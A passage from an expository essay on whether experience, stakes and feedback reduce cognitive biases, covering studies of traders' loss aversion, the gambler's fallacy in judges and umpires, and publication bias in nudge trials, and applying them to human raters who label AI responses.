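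Engelmann and Hollard also question what people learn from experience. They distinguish uncertainty about which object to choose from uncertainty about trading, and conjecture that uncertainty about trading matters more. Experienced dealers may simply be comfortable with trading. The equivalent for a rater would be getting used to the labelling tool. That might prevent mistakes caused by an unfamiliar screen, but it wouldn't obviously weaken a preference for confident prose.

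List's results led him to expect that professionals would also be less prone to myopic loss aversion. People with this bias give losses more weight than equal gains and judge risky investments over too short a period, so they see many small losses and avoid investments that would pay off in the long run. Haigh and List (2005) tested this expectation in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* with 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students.

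In Haigh and List's 2002 working paper, participants received 100 units in each of nine rounds and decided how many to bet. A bet had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-in-three chance of losing it. One group bet and learned the result every round. The other set the same bet for three rounds at a time and learned only the combined result.

Let $\lambda$ be how heavily a person weighs a loss compared with an equal gain. For someone who judges each round separately, a bet of one unit is attractive if

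$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2.5) - \tfrac{2}{3}\lambda > 0$$

which holds when $\lambda$ is below 1.25. For someone who judges three rounds together, the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{27}(7.5) + \tfrac{6}{27}(4) + \tfrac{12}{27}(0.5) - \tfrac{8}{27}(3\lambda) > 0$$

The terms cover three wins, two wins, one win and none. A person would accept the block of three bets when $\lambda$ is below about 1.56, because a single round loses money two thirds of the time but three rounds together do so only 30% of the time. A person with a $\lambda$ of 1.4 would therefore turn down the single bet but accept the same bet in a block of three.

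| Average bet, out of 100 units | Result after every round | Result after every three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Students | 51 | 62.5 | 11.5 |

The timing of feedback shifted the traders' bets more than twice as much as the students'. Low stakes probably don't explain this, since traders earned four cents per unit while students earned one, and the median trader made about $40 in 25 minutes.

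The evidence that traders are more biased than students is weaker than the table suggests. When participants saw results after every round, the two groups' bets did not differ significantly. In a second part, where they bet their own winnings, the difference between the groups was only marginal. The 54 "traders" also included clerks and other floor staff, though the researchers found no significant difference between types of participant. The safer conclusion is that professional experience had not removed the bias.

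This experiment had professionals play a lottery in a room, so it did not test how they behave in their ordinary work. The summary *Myopic Loss Aversion* describes a later field experiment that also found the bias in professional traders.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Most people underestimate how often chance produces streaks. Slides by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) compare an imagined series of 21 coin flips, in which the same side never comes up more than twice in a row, with a real one that contains two runs of five. A loan officer who makes this mistake may feel, after approving two applications in a row, that the next one is probably bad.

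Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for the fallacy in asylum rulings, reviews of loan applications, and baseball umpires' calls on pitches. In all three, people were less likely to make a decision if they had just made the same one, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. In a summary for PBS's *How gambler's fallacy affects your decision making*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research calls this a "slight bias".

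A slight bias of this kind is hard to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge should grant half of all applications but grants 48% of those that follow a grant and 52% of those that follow a refusal. The judge still grants half overall, but the previous case changes the outcome of about one case in fifty.

The cause of this pattern is less certain. The gambler's fallacy fits the evidence better than quotas, learning, or a wish to treat everyone fairly, but Chen, Moskowitz and Shue could not fully rule out a contrast effect like the one in Scholer's raters. A labelling study could separate these two explanations by having raters read some items without judging them. Those items should still influence the next label if the cause is a contrast effect, but not if raters tend to alternate their own decisions.

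The professionals' decisions moved away from their previous one, whereas Bing's labels leaned towards the first label of a session. The evidence from courts and baseball is therefore a reason to test for order effects in labelling, but a poor basis for choosing which way to correct them. Giving each rater the items in a different random order is safer, because the errors then fall on different items for different raters and mostly average out.

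The bias was stronger among less experienced decision-makers and those with weaker incentives to be accurate. It was also stronger after longer streaks and when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time. The last two conditions apply more to a rater who judges hundreds of similar items in one sitting than to an asylum judge.

People with moderate approval rates were more affected than those who nearly always decided the same way, as the choice formula would predict.

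### Smaller effects without a change of setting

A bias rate measured at work can also be lower than the published rate because the published rate was too high, even when the people and task are the same. The clearest evidence comes from nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that steer people without banning options or paying them.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudges from academic journals with those from two "nudge units" that run trials with US government agencies. Both sets came from randomised trials of real choices. The researchers excluded laboratory experiments, so the table doesn't compare the laboratory with the field. Take-up is the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting a vaccine.

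| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,337 | 23.6 million |
| Average increase in take-up, in percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Median increase | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median effect that a trial could reliably detect | 6.3 | 0.8 |

The last two rows help explain the difference in effects. "Reliably" means 80% of the time. In a trial that can detect a 6.3-point effect that often, a result is usually statistically significant only if it exceeds about 4.4 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a significant result from such a trial must overestimate it at least threefold. When researchers don't submit nonsignificant results, or journals reject them, the published average becomes far too high. Small samples alone wouldn't cause this, because overestimates and underestimates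 would balance out if every result were published.

The published trials show signs of this selection. The usual threshold for significance is a $t$ statistic of 1.96. The strongest result was between 1.96 and 2.96 in nine papers, but between 0.96 and 1.96 in only two. The nudge units, which kept records of all their trials, had no such jump at the threshold. DellaVigna and Linos estimate from these patterns that trials without a significant result were ten times less likely to be written up and published.

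Without selective publication, the average effect in journals would have been an estimated 3.9 points. Selective publication would therefore account for 4.8 points of the 7.3-point gap, or about two thirds. (The paper gives a range of 60–70% in one place and about 70% in another.) Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. For example, 28% of the journals' nudges involved in-person contact, compared with under 1% of the units' nudges, and in-person nudges tended to have larger effects. Academic involvement made little difference, since government trials with an academic partner had an average effect of about 1 point.

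The breakdown is less precise than these percentages suggest. The estimate of 3.9 points has a standard error of 1.9, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 8. DellaVigna and Linos concluded in their 2020 working paper that publication bias could account for the whole gap, but they lowered its share in the published version.

The same selection could affect research on raters, but a company can't correct for it by dividing every published bias rate by six, because a nudge isn't a labelling bias. A striking rate from a small study with several conditions is the most doubtful, while a large preregistered experiment, such as Cheng's on sycophantic replies, is less exposed. Field evidence can be selective too, because a company may publish the biases it finds in its labels and never mention the checks that found none.

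Selective reporting can also happen inside a company. If a team tests its raters for twenty biases and reports only the two significant results, whoever designs the corrections will probably overcorrect. The nudge units avoided this by keeping every result. Their experience may also have made practitioners' expectations more realistic. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the units' average effect, the median practitioner said 1.95 points and the median academic said 4, though only 28 practitioners answered.

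### Which of these conditions paid raters meet

Raters get plenty of repetition, but the evidence on whether repetition reduces bias is mixed. The most experienced dealers had lost their reluctance to trade, and less experienced decision-makers alternated more between decisions. But traders still showed myopic loss aversion after years on the trading floor. A company therefore can't assume that a bias will fade as its raters gain experience.

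One explanation is that repetition helps only when people find out about their mistakes. None of these studies tested this directly, and most raters would have little chance to benefit. A rater who chooses an answer because it sounds confident usually never learns that it was wrong, and many preference labels have no correct answer. Even where gold questions exist, raters can't tell from a score of 80% that most of their errors came from choosing the answer on the left of the screen. They would need feedback on the pattern of their errors to correct that.

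More feedback isn't always better. In Haigh and List's experiment, people who saw results frequently bet less on a favourable gamble because they saw frequent losses. In Wolfe's contests on DiagnosUs, feedback made raters miss more of the rare melanomas because it showed them few positive cases. Before adding feedback, a company should consider what else its raters will learn from it.

High stakes offer limited protection against bias. An asylum ruling can decide the course of someone's life, yet the judges were still influenced by their previous decision. In Chen, Moskowitz and Shue's data, the bias was weaker when decision-makers themselves had stronger incentives to be accurate. Raters have such incentives if audits affect their pay or employment, but the incentive is to satisfy the auditors, which doesn't help if the auditors share the bias.

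Markets also have a safeguard that labelling lacks. Haigh and List cite an old argument in economics that prices depend on people at the margin rather than on the average person. A few unbiased traders can profit from other people's mistakes, and their trades move prices closer to their correct level. A rater who notices that an answer is padded has only one vote, and is outvoted if most of the other raters are fooled by the padding.
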